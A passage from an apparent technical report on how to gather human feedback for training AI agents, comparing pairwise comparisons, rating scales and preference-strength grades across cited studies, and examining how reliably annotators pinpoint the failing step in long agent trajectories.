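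A developer can't use the theorem to choose a format, however, because its bounds for comparisons are too far apart. Since κ is the product of two probabilities that add up to one, it is never more than 1/4. At that value the constants in front of dσ_o²/n are 0.0002 and 80, which differ by a factor of 400,000. For smaller κ the gap is wider, and when B equals σ_o the factor is about 570 million. Even in the best case, comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if σ_o is less than 0.11σ_c, and scores only if σ_o is more than 71σ_c. For any real engineer, σ_o is almost certain to fall between those two values.

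For attempts of similar quality and a large number of judgements, the Fisher information gives a constant of π/4, or about 0.79. Comparisons then beat scores, per judgement, if σ_o is below 1.13σ_c. An engineer who compared two attempts by scoring both in her head would have a σ_o of 1.41σ_c, because the noise in both scores would enter the difference. She would have to cut that noise by 20% to reach 1.13σ_c, which is the break-even rule again.

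The choice of pairs also affects the error. In the 2015 version, Shah and colleagues prove that comparing every attempt with one common reference attempt is as good as comparing all possible pairs, up to a constant factor. Comparing each attempt only with the next in a chain is much worse, as is splitting the attempts into two groups joined by a single comparison. In those designs, the worst-case total error grows at least as fast as d³/n, instead of d²/n.

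The original paper recommends running a pilot to collect a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers, estimating the noise, and using comparisons if theirs is low enough. In the researchers' own data, the advantage of comparisons varied by task. They repeatedly drew five workers from each format, estimated the true values from their answers, and rescaled both the estimates and the truth to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51. For spelling it was 0.36 and 0.35, so scores did just as well even though individual scores had been wrong more often than individual comparisons. The rescaling also helped the comparisons, since it supplied the top and bottom of the scale, which can't be determined from comparisons alone.

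A pilot study can also choose a rating format by checking ratings against comparisons. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of images enlarged by AI, began with a trial on 50 images. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so comparing every pair in the full dataset would have been impractical. Ratings matched the comparisons better when raters did not see the original image, so the researchers adopted that format. An agent developer could do the same with a few dozen trajectories, though matching the comparisons is good evidence only if the comparisons are sound.

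### Translation: from raters to a trained system

Shah and colleagues didn't train anything on their workers' answers. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both scores and comparisons from raters and used each to train a translation system. They were motivated by an earlier attempt to train a translation system on 148,000 ratings of translated product titles, which an online shop had collected on a five-star scale. That system had failed to learn from the ratings, apparently because they were too unreliable.

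Two systems each translated 400 sentences from German talks into English, producing 400 pairs of translations. Sixteen university students, fluent in both languages, rated single translations on a five-point scale. Fourteen others chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. The researchers repeated some items so they could also measure each student's agreement with their own earlier answers. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

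| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.282 | not possible |
| Agreement of raters with themselves (average) | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Agreement between raters, most self-consistent raters only | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Agreement between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Gain in the trained system (BLEU points) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

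Agreement between raters was poor and practically the same in both formats. Raters agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The students found comparing only slightly easier than rating (5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale of ease). The alphas are not strictly comparable, because one uses the distances between ratings and the other uses the order of the answers.

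Standardising a rater's scores means subtracting their average from each one and dividing by their standard deviation. Strict and generous raters then have the same average and spread. The rise from 0.231 to 0.282 suggests that part of the disagreement came from different uses of the scale. Comparisons can't be corrected this way, because a choice between two translations doesn't show how strict the rater is.

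Kreutzer and colleagues then looked for the source of the remaining disagreement by discarding data in two ways. First, they dropped the raters who contradicted themselves most. This left eight of the sixteen students who gave ratings, and agreement among them rose to 0.506. More of the students who rated had been inconsistent with themselves than of those who compared, so dropping them removed much of the noise. When the researchers instead dropped up to 30% of the items, those with the most varied judgements, agreement rose by only 0.04 on ratings but by 0.11 on comparisons. Comparisons go wrong on particular pairs that even a careful rater can't answer well, such as two translations with different but equally bad errors.

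Filtering raters raised agreement on comparisons to 0.391, more than filtering items did, though it left only five of the fourteen raters. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) later wrote in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that filtering items had worked best for comparisons, which the original figures don't quite support. Filtering items is also partly circular, since removing the items that people disagree about is bound to raise agreement. Removing raters who contradict themselves is a better test, because the remaining raters won't necessarily agree with one another.

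The researchers then trained reward models, using squared error for the ratings and the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons. On new translations, the rank correlation between predicted reward and a standard measure of translation errors had a magnitude of 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the comparisons model. When the researchers trained both on simulated judgements without human noise, computed from reference translations, the figures were 0.26 and 0.13. Human inconsistency therefore can't be the main reason the comparisons model did badly. It had only 400 pairs to learn from, while the ratings model had 800 translations, and each pair gave it less information.

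Finally, the reward models were used to train a translation system, a small recurrent network typical of 2018. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale up to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model based on ratings and to 27.8 with the one based on comparisons. Both gains are small compared with the seven points that training on reference translations would have added.

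Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable feedback produces better reward models, which in turn produce better translations, but one of their own results weakens this conclusion. Using only the eight most consistent raters raised agreement (alpha) from 0.282 to 0.506 but left the trained system's score unchanged at 28.1. The extra reliability apparently only made up for losing half of the raters. A developer who has already paid for all the judgements therefore has little reason to discard any just because filtering raises alpha.

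### Expert judges and image captions

Crowd workers and students may not behave like experts. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues recruited fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies to judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and fifty paintings in each. Each expert first scored their category's fifty paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on the same aspects, with ties allowed. In total, the experts gave 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons.

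The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several judges' rankings match and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores. But each expert compared each painting about 24 times on each aspect and scored it only once, so the rankings from comparisons averaged over many more judgements. Agreement on single judgements is a fairer test, and it was also higher for comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into wins, ties and losses on the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) was 0.306, against 0.373 for the direct comparisons. All five experts agreed on 29% of the converted judgements and 42% of the direct ones.

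This is good evidence that comparisons can be more reliable than scores among experts too. The advantage tended to be larger on the more subjective aspects, whereas in the crowd experiments matters of opinion gained least. Ties could explain part of the advantage, because scoring fifty paintings on five levels produces many ties when the scores are converted to comparisons. Familiarity could also have contributed, because the experts did all the scoring first and so knew the paintings by the time they compared them, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

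Scoring took the fifteen experts about 7 hours in total, while comparing took about 108. One expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, gave a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores, which took less than an hour and a half in all, gave a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. The 0.91 is slightly inflated because the three experts make up more than half of the panel they are measured against. Even so, a developer with a fixed budget might well do better to hire more experts to score than to have a few compare half of all possible pairs.

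Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, ran a much smaller test. Eight people answered ten questions in each of three formats. They rated how well a caption described its image, chose which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and chose the better of two captions for one image. Average agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.69 for ratings converted into comparisons, 0.85 for comparisons between different images and 0.78 for comparisons between captions of the same image. Comparing was only slightly faster than rating, at about 9.5 seconds a question against 10.2, because people had to read two captions instead of one.

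The figure of 0.85 is high largely because of the choice of questions. In earlier ratings by other people, the captions in those pairs had differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, so most of the choices were obvious. Captions of the same image differed by 1.16 points. The average difference between two captions that people rated singly works out at about 1.4 points. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.78 with 0.69. This is a moderate advantage for comparisons, but with ten questions and eight people it could easily be due to chance.

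Minni and colleagues also trained two models on equal numbers of labels, one on ratings and one on comparisons. The model trained on comparisons was about 1% worse at ranking new captions. Its scores also had a lower linear correlation with the true ratings (0.87 against 0.91), as one would expect if it had learned the order of captions but not the distances between them. However, the researchers derived the comparisons from averaged ratings rather than asking people to choose between captions, so the experiment measures the loss from discarding detail but not any reliability that direct comparison might add.

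### Experts who use the scale differently

A common argument for comparisons is that one person's 7 is another person's 5. This *miscalibration* can be large even among specialists with clear instructions. Zhao and colleagues gave their experts reference paintings for every level of a 1-to-5 scale to consult throughout the scoring. The experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of paintings, and another to 81%.

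Comparisons by one person avoid the problem. An engineer who adds two points to every score, or stretches the top of the scale, still ranks the same attempt higher. Standardising scores removes simple differences in strictness and spread, as it did for the translations, but it needs enough scores from each person to estimate an average and a standard deviation. When the chair of a large machine learning conference tried to adjust for reviewers' differences in 2012, the adjustment generally made matters worse. Conference reviewers see only a few papers each, and an engineer who needs 20 minutes to read each trajectory will also score relatively few.

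Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that even if nothing is known about how people use the scale, their scores can hold useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks the items. Many researchers had concluded that only the order was worth keeping. In the paper's model, reviewer j reports f_j(x) for an item of true quality x, where f_j can be any function that rises with quality, even one chosen by an opponent who wants the method to fail.

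Suppose two engineers each score one of two attempts, assigned at random. Neither engineer sees both attempts, so anyone who uses only the order of each engineer's scores has to guess which attempt is better. Choosing the attempt with the higher score can be no better than guessing. For example, suppose the true qualities are 0.8 and 0.3, and one engineer reports them exactly while the other adds 1. The second engineer's score is always higher, so this rule picks whichever attempt she judged and is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing for every possible pair of engineers.

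A rule with some randomness in it does. If the two scores are y₁ and y₂, choose the attempt with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

and otherwise choose the other. The wider the gap between the scores, the more the rule trusts it. If the generous engineer gets the better attempt, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, the gap is 1.5, and the rule picks the right attempt with probability 0.80. If she gets the worse attempt, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8, the gap is only 0.5, and the rule is right with probability 0.33. On average it is right 57% of the time.

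This works for any two rising functions. If a gap counts as positive when the better attempt has the higher score, the gaps from the two possible assignments add up to f₁(better) − f₁(worse) + f₂(better) − f₂(worse). This sum is always positive because each engineer alone would score the better attempt higher. So if one assignment gives a gap in the wrong direction, the other gives a wider gap in the right direction, and a rule that gives more weight to wide gaps will be right more than half the time. Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of many items, where a method that uses scores beats every method that uses only order, provided all true rankings are equally likely beforehand.

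The gain is modest, and the rule can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation with a biased reviewer, this kind of rule was right about 55% of the time. With two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it was right only about 62% of the time, although choosing the higher score would have been right every time. The result is useful mainly because it removes a supposed theoretical reason for discarding scores.

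Wang and Shah assume that a person's scores and direct comparisons would rank items in the same order. The Mechanical Turk experiments showed that this assumption fails for quick tasks, so Wang and Shah exclude them and focus on work like peer review, where people spend a long time on each item. Reading a trajectory of 150 steps is closer to peer review than to a quick task like guessing the distance between two cities, but nobody has shown that engineers' scores and comparisons rank trajectories in the same order.

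### What a comparison leaves out

An engineer may prefer attempt A to attempt B when both are excellent repairs, or when both failed and A did slightly less damage. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, comparisons alone can't determine how high the reward for either attempt should be. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that "no preference" between two translations has the same problem, since it doesn't show whether both were good or both were bad.

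Adding a constant to every reward does little harm in training, which mostly depends on which attempts score higher than others. But it is a problem for a developer who needs to know whether the best attempt is good enough to use. A related problem is that if engineers compare only attempts at the same task, their answers don't show which task the agent handles better. As Shah and colleagues note, qualities can be estimated on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links all the items. A reward model may still produce an estimate across tasks from what the attempts have in common, but the engineers' answers don't constrain it.

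Comparisons are also less reliable when the items are close in quality. The students who compared translations had most trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad, and the caption raters agreed less when the captions were closer in quality. Adding a tie option only partly helps, because people differ in when they use it, which brings back some of the miscalibration that comparisons are supposed to avoid. Among the art experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%, and experts who gave more ties tended to agree less with the others.

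A comparison carries the most information when the two attempts are nearly equal, which is also when two experts are most likely to disagree. Their disagreement suggests that the gap is small, so low agreement on close pairs isn't always a reason to drop them. A developer who removes every disputed pair will report a better kappa but may lose the judgements that best separate similar attempts. This holds only if the experts are judging the same quality with random error, not if they apply different standards.

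Comparisons show which item is better but not how good either one is, and scores can add that information. For each category and aspect, Zhao and colleagues picked up to six paintings on which the experts' scores differed least and used their average scores as fixed points on the scale. The comparisons then determined the order of all the paintings. Two methods of converting comparisons to a five-point scale gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points with these fixed points and 0.28 without them. For agents, collecting both kinds of feedback takes little extra time, since an engineer who compares two trajectories has already read them.

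## How many levels should a rating scale have?

A developer who asks for scores has to choose their resolution, from two levels to a hundred or more. In theory, the number of levels worth having depends on how noisy the expert is. Suppose the engineer's impression of an attempt has noise with standard deviation s, and she reports the nearest level on a scale whose levels are w apart. Rounding adds an error with a variance of about w²/12, so the share of information that survives is roughly

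$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + w^2/12}$$

If an expert's noise is two points on a ten-point scale, steps of one point keep 98% of the information in her impression, and steps of two points keep 92%. A two-level rating keeps at most 64%. Once the steps are smaller than the noise, more levels add almost no information, so the choice of how many to use should depend on whether extra levels make her judgements noisier.

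### Robot clips judged twice

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 crowd workers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Each clip showed one movement, and the clips came from three successful attempts and three failures. After every clip, 45 of the workers clicked "good" or "bad", and the other 45 chose a number from 0 to 10. All of them then judged the same clips again, without knowing that they were repeats.

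The table shows how often workers agreed with themselves and how often they would be expected to by guessing, if all answers were equally likely. The last column corrects for chance in the same way as kappa.

| Answers | Self-agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 |
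| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are less consistent than verdicts if only exact matches count, but that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed. For a middling score, a two-point allowance accepts five of the eleven possible answers. Chance agreement with this allowance is 40%, compared with 50% for verdicts. After correcting for chance agreement, scores are more consistent than verdicts.

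That advantage depends on the workers having used the whole scale, and some gave mostly high scores. Workers who used only the numbers from 5 to 10, equally often, would match within two points 67% of the time by chance. Agreement corrected for chance would then be 0.33, well below the figure for verdicts. So we can't tell from the agreement rates which format was more reliable, but we can roughly estimate the noise in the scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, the three rates for scores imply a standard deviation of between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Steps of one point would then keep about 95% of the information, so they are not too fine even for crowd workers.

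Near-agreement can also hide how weakly two annotators' ratings correlate. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Two annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning were within one point of each other 81.5% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.45. For similarity in form, near-agreement was slightly higher, at 84.1%, while the correlation was much higher, at 0.69.

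Some of the inconsistency in the robot study was drift rather than random noise. More than half of the workers in each group judged the robot more favourably the second time. The overall pattern of answers changed significantly for 27 of the 45 workers who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave verdicts. The difference doesn't prove that scores drift more, because a hundred scores can reveal a smaller shift than a hundred verdicts can.

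Yu and colleagues also compared the workers' answers with estimates of how good each movement was, which came from a robot controller they had trained on objective rewards. Scores and verdicts correlated with these estimates about equally well, with no significant difference on any of three measures. The average session took only 34 seconds longer with scores (29 minutes 56 seconds) than with verdicts (29 minutes 22 seconds).

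### Recovering what a score means

Yu and colleagues then trained robots on the answers, using TAMER, a method that treats a person's feedback as the reward. TAMER works poorly without negative rewards, so they subtracted 5 from each raw score. For a worker who gives poor movements a 6 and good ones a 9, this turns every movement into something to encourage. Their own method, STEADY, tries to work out what each worker meant by a score:

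1. The algorithm splits the worker's first 20 scores at their average. Scores above the average start a "positive" distribution and the rest start a "negative" one.
2. It tries each new score in both distributions and keeps it in whichever one makes the two lie further apart. (The distance is roughly how many points the scores in one would have to move, on average, to match the other.) The score now has a good-or-bad label.
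3. It calculates a confidence weight from the score's position. Let φ be the distribution that the score f has joined, μ its mean and μ′ the mean of the other distribution. If f lies on the far side of μ from the other distribution, the weight is

$$c(f) = 1 + \left|\int_{\mu'}^{\mu}\varphi(x)\,dx\right| + \left|\int_{\mu}^{f}\varphi(x)\,dx\right|$$

   If f lies on the near side, the algorithm subtracts the first integral instead of adding it, which usually brings the weight below 1.

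4. If the score fits both distributions, the algorithm moves the lowest positive score to the negative side and the highest negative score to the positive side, which reduces the overlap.
5. The reward is the weight, with a plus sign for "good" and a minus sign for "bad".

The worker's 6 now counts as criticism and the 9 as praise, and an unusually high 10 counts for more than a 9.

The researchers trained 45 controllers with each method, one per worker, and ran each controller ten times on the real robot. Total reward per run could range from −50 to 14. On average, controllers trained with STEADY earned 4.22 more than those trained on two-way verdicts and 5.12 more than those trained on raw scores. Raw scores therefore did slightly worse than verdicts, and their extra detail was useful only after processing.

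Two simpler ways of using the scores did worse than STEADY. Calling every score above 5 "good" gave results 4.99 lower, and calling every score above the worker's recent average "good" gave results 6.07 lower. Both also did worse than verdicts that workers gave directly. This fits Shah and colleagues' argument that asking for a score and simplifying it later is not the same as asking for a verdict, although the differences here are small. Like STEADY, the recent average adapts to generous workers, so its worse result suggests that the confidence weight contributed much of STEADY's gain, but Yu and colleagues didn't test the label and the weight separately.

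### Finer labels without human noise

Comparisons can have levels too, such as "slightly better" and "much better". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that finer labels are better for training a reward model, under one assumption. Each label is a number from 0 (response B is better) to 1 (response A is better), and they assume that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A, however many levels the scale has.

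If 80% of people prefer A, a two-way label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If ties are allowed and count as 0.5, the label can be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. On a five-level scale of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the label can be exactly 0.8 every time. The reward model learns from such labels by minimising

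$$-Z\log\sigma(R(A)-R(B)) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(R(B)-R(A))$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With two-way labels, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit pure noise. Finer labels never increase it, and a lower value means that results on the training data are a better guide to results on new data.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction by training two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, as reward models. The table shows how often the models picked the better response on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

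| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact value of z | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both Llama and Gemma. Going from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. Differences on the held-out pairs were tiny, and for Gemma they didn't quite follow the predicted order.

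Liu and colleagues simulated these labels rather than collecting them from people. They took z from the scores of a larger reward model and drew the two-, three- and five-level labels at random around it. This procedure made the finer labels less noisy, so the experiment measures how much the extra detail helps when it doesn't reduce reliability.

The assumption is also hard for human annotators to satisfy, because they know how strongly they prefer a response but not how many other people would agree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, but each annotator would then have to predict other people's preferences.

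### What questionnaires show

Psychologists have studied the number of response options for decades, mostly in questionnaires where people describe themselves. In these studies, reliability usually means the share of variation in people's overall scores that is not measurement error. Researchers estimate it by having each person answer the questionnaire once.

Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 Taiwanese pupils a test of six career interests, with ten items on each. Different groups used different scales, from five points to a continuous line. Average reliability across the six interests was 0.72 with five points, 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. It stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 up to 20 points, then reached 0.87 with 101 points and 0.88 on the continuous line. The gains slowed at about 7.6 options.

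The older studies that Yang and colleagues review conflict. In several, reliability stopped rising at about seven options, and in one it was lower with more than ten, but in others it kept rising slowly. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, which covers scales for patients, cites an analysis that found four to six options best, because researchers who used more usually had to merge some to fit their statistical model. The best number may also depend on how practiced the respondents are. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire* found that adults in three countries couldn't reliably distinguish all seven of the questionnaire's options, and cites advice to use five levels with the general public but seven with able or experienced respondents.

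Part of the apparent benefit of long scales may come from people's habits in using them. Someone who always picks the extremes gives consistent answers, which raises estimated reliability without revealing more about the person's interests. According to *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, such habits can account for up to 25% of the variation in scores. They don't seem to explain the whole benefit, though. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* corrected for differences in how people use a scale and still found reliability of 0.64 to 0.67 with four points and 0.72 to 0.82 with eleven.

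A developer usually has one score per attempt, while a questionnaire adds up many items, so some of the rounding errors cancel out. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, replacing a three-point scale with a continuous one raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 on an 11-item test, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on a 61-item test. A developer therefore probably loses more reliability from a coarse scale than a psychologist using a questionnaire does.

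There is less evidence from people who judge language models. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students scored 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Their average scores were highly reliable on all three scales, but averaging twelve people's scores can hide a lot of individual noise. Agreement between these averages and language models' scores was highest on the 0-to-5 scale and lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, so it didn't fall steadily as the scale got longer. The students could also give fractions such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment varied the range of the scale more than the number of levels.

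In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people used a five-level scale to rate whether a language model had corrected an error. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 on the five levels and 0.68 after the researchers merged them into "corrected" and "not corrected". The lower agreement on five levels is a reason to be careful with the fine distinctions. They are still worth collecting, since the annotators used all five levels and the merged labels were fairly reliable.

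### "Slightly better" and "much better"

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. They chose among six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.489.

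The researchers then kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs with an average grade close to zero.

The unfiltered kappa of 0.489 is a much better guide to how far annotators agree, because the filter would have produced a similar rise even if the grades were random. If three annotators chose among the six grades at random, the filter would reject 72% of their pairs, and kappa on the rest would be about 0.8. With five random annotators, it would reject none. At least three of the five always favour the same response, so their grades are within two points of one another.

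Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of filter for the larger *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so its kappa of 0.890 needs the same caution. This dataset has over 40,000 pairs, including code judged by people with software engineering experience. Annotators from one company mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, while those from a second company, who judged responses in other languages, gave more hedged grades. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, but the companies may also have trained their annotators to use the grades differently. If so, "slightly better" doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

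*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tests on HelpSteer3 whether a strong grade shows that the direction of the preference is dependable. It holds back one annotator's grade and looks at pairs where the others all favoured the same response. The held-back annotator agreed on the direction 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. But the data filter guarantees the 100%, because it requires the grades for a pair to be within two points of each other. If two grades average more than 1.5, at least one is 2 or 3, so the third can't favour the other response.

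*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a fairer test. Ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance.

The researchers then trained their model on only the 291 "much better" answers, leaving out 382 slight preferences. If ties are ignored, the earlier formula converts the two repeat rates to accuracies of about 85% for "much better" answers and 71% for slight preferences, or 0.38 and 0.13 bits per answer. The omitted answers together would then have carried over 40% as much information as those kept. Giving slight preferences less weight would probably have been better than leaving them out.

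### Does strength improve the reward model?

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If A is the preferred response and Δ = R(A) − R(B), the losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss pushes the rewards of the two responses further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data. The table gives RewardBench scores for models trained from scratch and for models first trained to predict helpfulness ratings on a five-level scale.

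| Use of strength | From scratch | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting each pair by preference strength raised the score by about one point, but using strength to set the distance between rewards added little or nothing. This makes sense if strong preferences are more dependable but the grades aren't evenly spaced. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, higher than any model trained from scratch on comparisons. The ratings still missed some differences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

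Newer methods avoid choosing the spacing by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the data determine where one grade ends and the next begins. If the boundaries of a grade are a and b, its probability is

$$P(a < \text{grade} \le b) = \sigma(b - \Delta) - \sigma(a - \Delta)$$

and training adjusts the boundaries along with the rewards. If annotators say "much better" readily, the boundary for that grade moves closer to zero. The resulting models matched or beat those with hand-set margins or weights on several benchmarks. They predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would do as well.

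Khorasani and colleagues combined margins with an adjustment for how uncertain preferences are on each prompt and a correction for response length. Another reward model scored the resulting language model's answers higher than those of a standard version in 65% to 68% of cases. Because they made all three changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the margins contributed.

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), isolates the effect better. It uses only the order of strengths, so that a clear preference should correspond to a larger reward difference than a slight one. It also ranks each annotator's answers separately, so one person's "clear" doesn't have to match another's. Even so, using annotators' stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant over 30 training runs.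 Measuring strength instead by how many of four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Four annotators' plain choices thus measured strength better than one person's own grade, but a developer who can afford only one expert per pair can't use this method.

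## Can experts tell which step of an agent's work went wrong?

An engineer could tell the developer far more by naming the one step of 150 that caused a failure than by giving only a verdict. The earlier figures of 1.9 and 5.7 bits depended on assumptions about how often she is right and how far off her mistakes are. Several research groups have asked people to find the failed step in real trajectories, so we can replace those assumptions with rough estimates.

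### What counts as the failed step

A failed attempt usually contains many errors, most of which didn't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three computer science undergraduates look for errors in 50 failed trajectories. All three marked the same 381 steps as wrong, an average of 7.6 per trajectory, but each trajectory had just one critical error. Of the other 331 errors, the agent later repaired 205, and 22 had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that the agent never used. The remaining 104 lasted until the end. To find the cause, an engineer therefore has to work out what happened to each error, which people find hard. The students' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 on which steps were wrong and only 0.38 on what happened to the errors afterwards.

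Later steps can also repeat an earlier error. In one trajectory from *LongRCA Bench*, an agent planning a three-day trip on a budget of 1,200 dollars mistook a nightly price of 317 dollars for the price of both nights. It then chose that accommodation, approved the budget and corrected a different sum, all using the wrong price. At the correct price, flights and accommodation alone would have cost 1,230 dollars. The reference answer is step 73, where the agent first misread a nightly price as the total, but for a different property. At step 74, it recorded the price of the property it eventually chose. The automatic evaluator failed the trip on common-sense grounds without running its budget test, so an annotator might have looked for a different cause.

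Many errors are discovered late. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that high-level mistakes by computer-use agents, such as a flawed plan, produced no error message and spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. In 60% of cases, they became apparent only at the final step.

"The step that went wrong" can mean several things. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked three different steps in each of 1,184 failed attempts by coding agents. In one attempt, the agent tried to enter a project's folder, but the command failed without a message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder and found out only when it tried to save its work to the project.

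| Definition | Step in this attempt | Median step, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error: the error that determines the eventual failure | 2 | 7 |
| Point of no return: the agent never recovers after this | 6 | about 12 |
| First visible sign of failure | 23 | about 16 |

Two engineers may agree completely about what happened even if one answers "step 2" and the other "step 23". In most datasets, annotators are asked to mark the earliest decisive error, which is the most useful of the three for correcting an agent but the hardest to check. Qi and colleagues define it as the earliest step where acting correctly, and continuing to do so, would have turned the failure into a success. Their annotators didn't rerun the agent, so they had to imagine what would have happened.

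### How far two annotators agree

In *LongRCA Bench*, published in August 2026, annotators used a shared definition to label long trajectories. The benchmark contains 1,140 failed attempts at software, terminal, travel, web and service tasks, averaging 156 steps. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. They practised on 100 trajectories first and typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each. They had rules for difficult cases. For example, if an instruction already contained the error, the instruction counted as the cause, not the step that carried it out. The students saw AI-written summaries of what the agent had done, but no AI opinion about the cause.

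The agents worked in teams, so the students also named the role responsible, such as the planner, the accommodation specialist or the checker. At least two students judged each of 294 trajectories, which gives 310 pairs of judgements made before anyone resolved the disagreements.

| What the two students had to match on | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 40.3% | 1% | 0.40 |
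| Step, to within 5 | 50.3% | 7% | 0.47 |
| Step, to within 20 | 61.9% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Responsible role | 66.1% | 30% | 0.51 |

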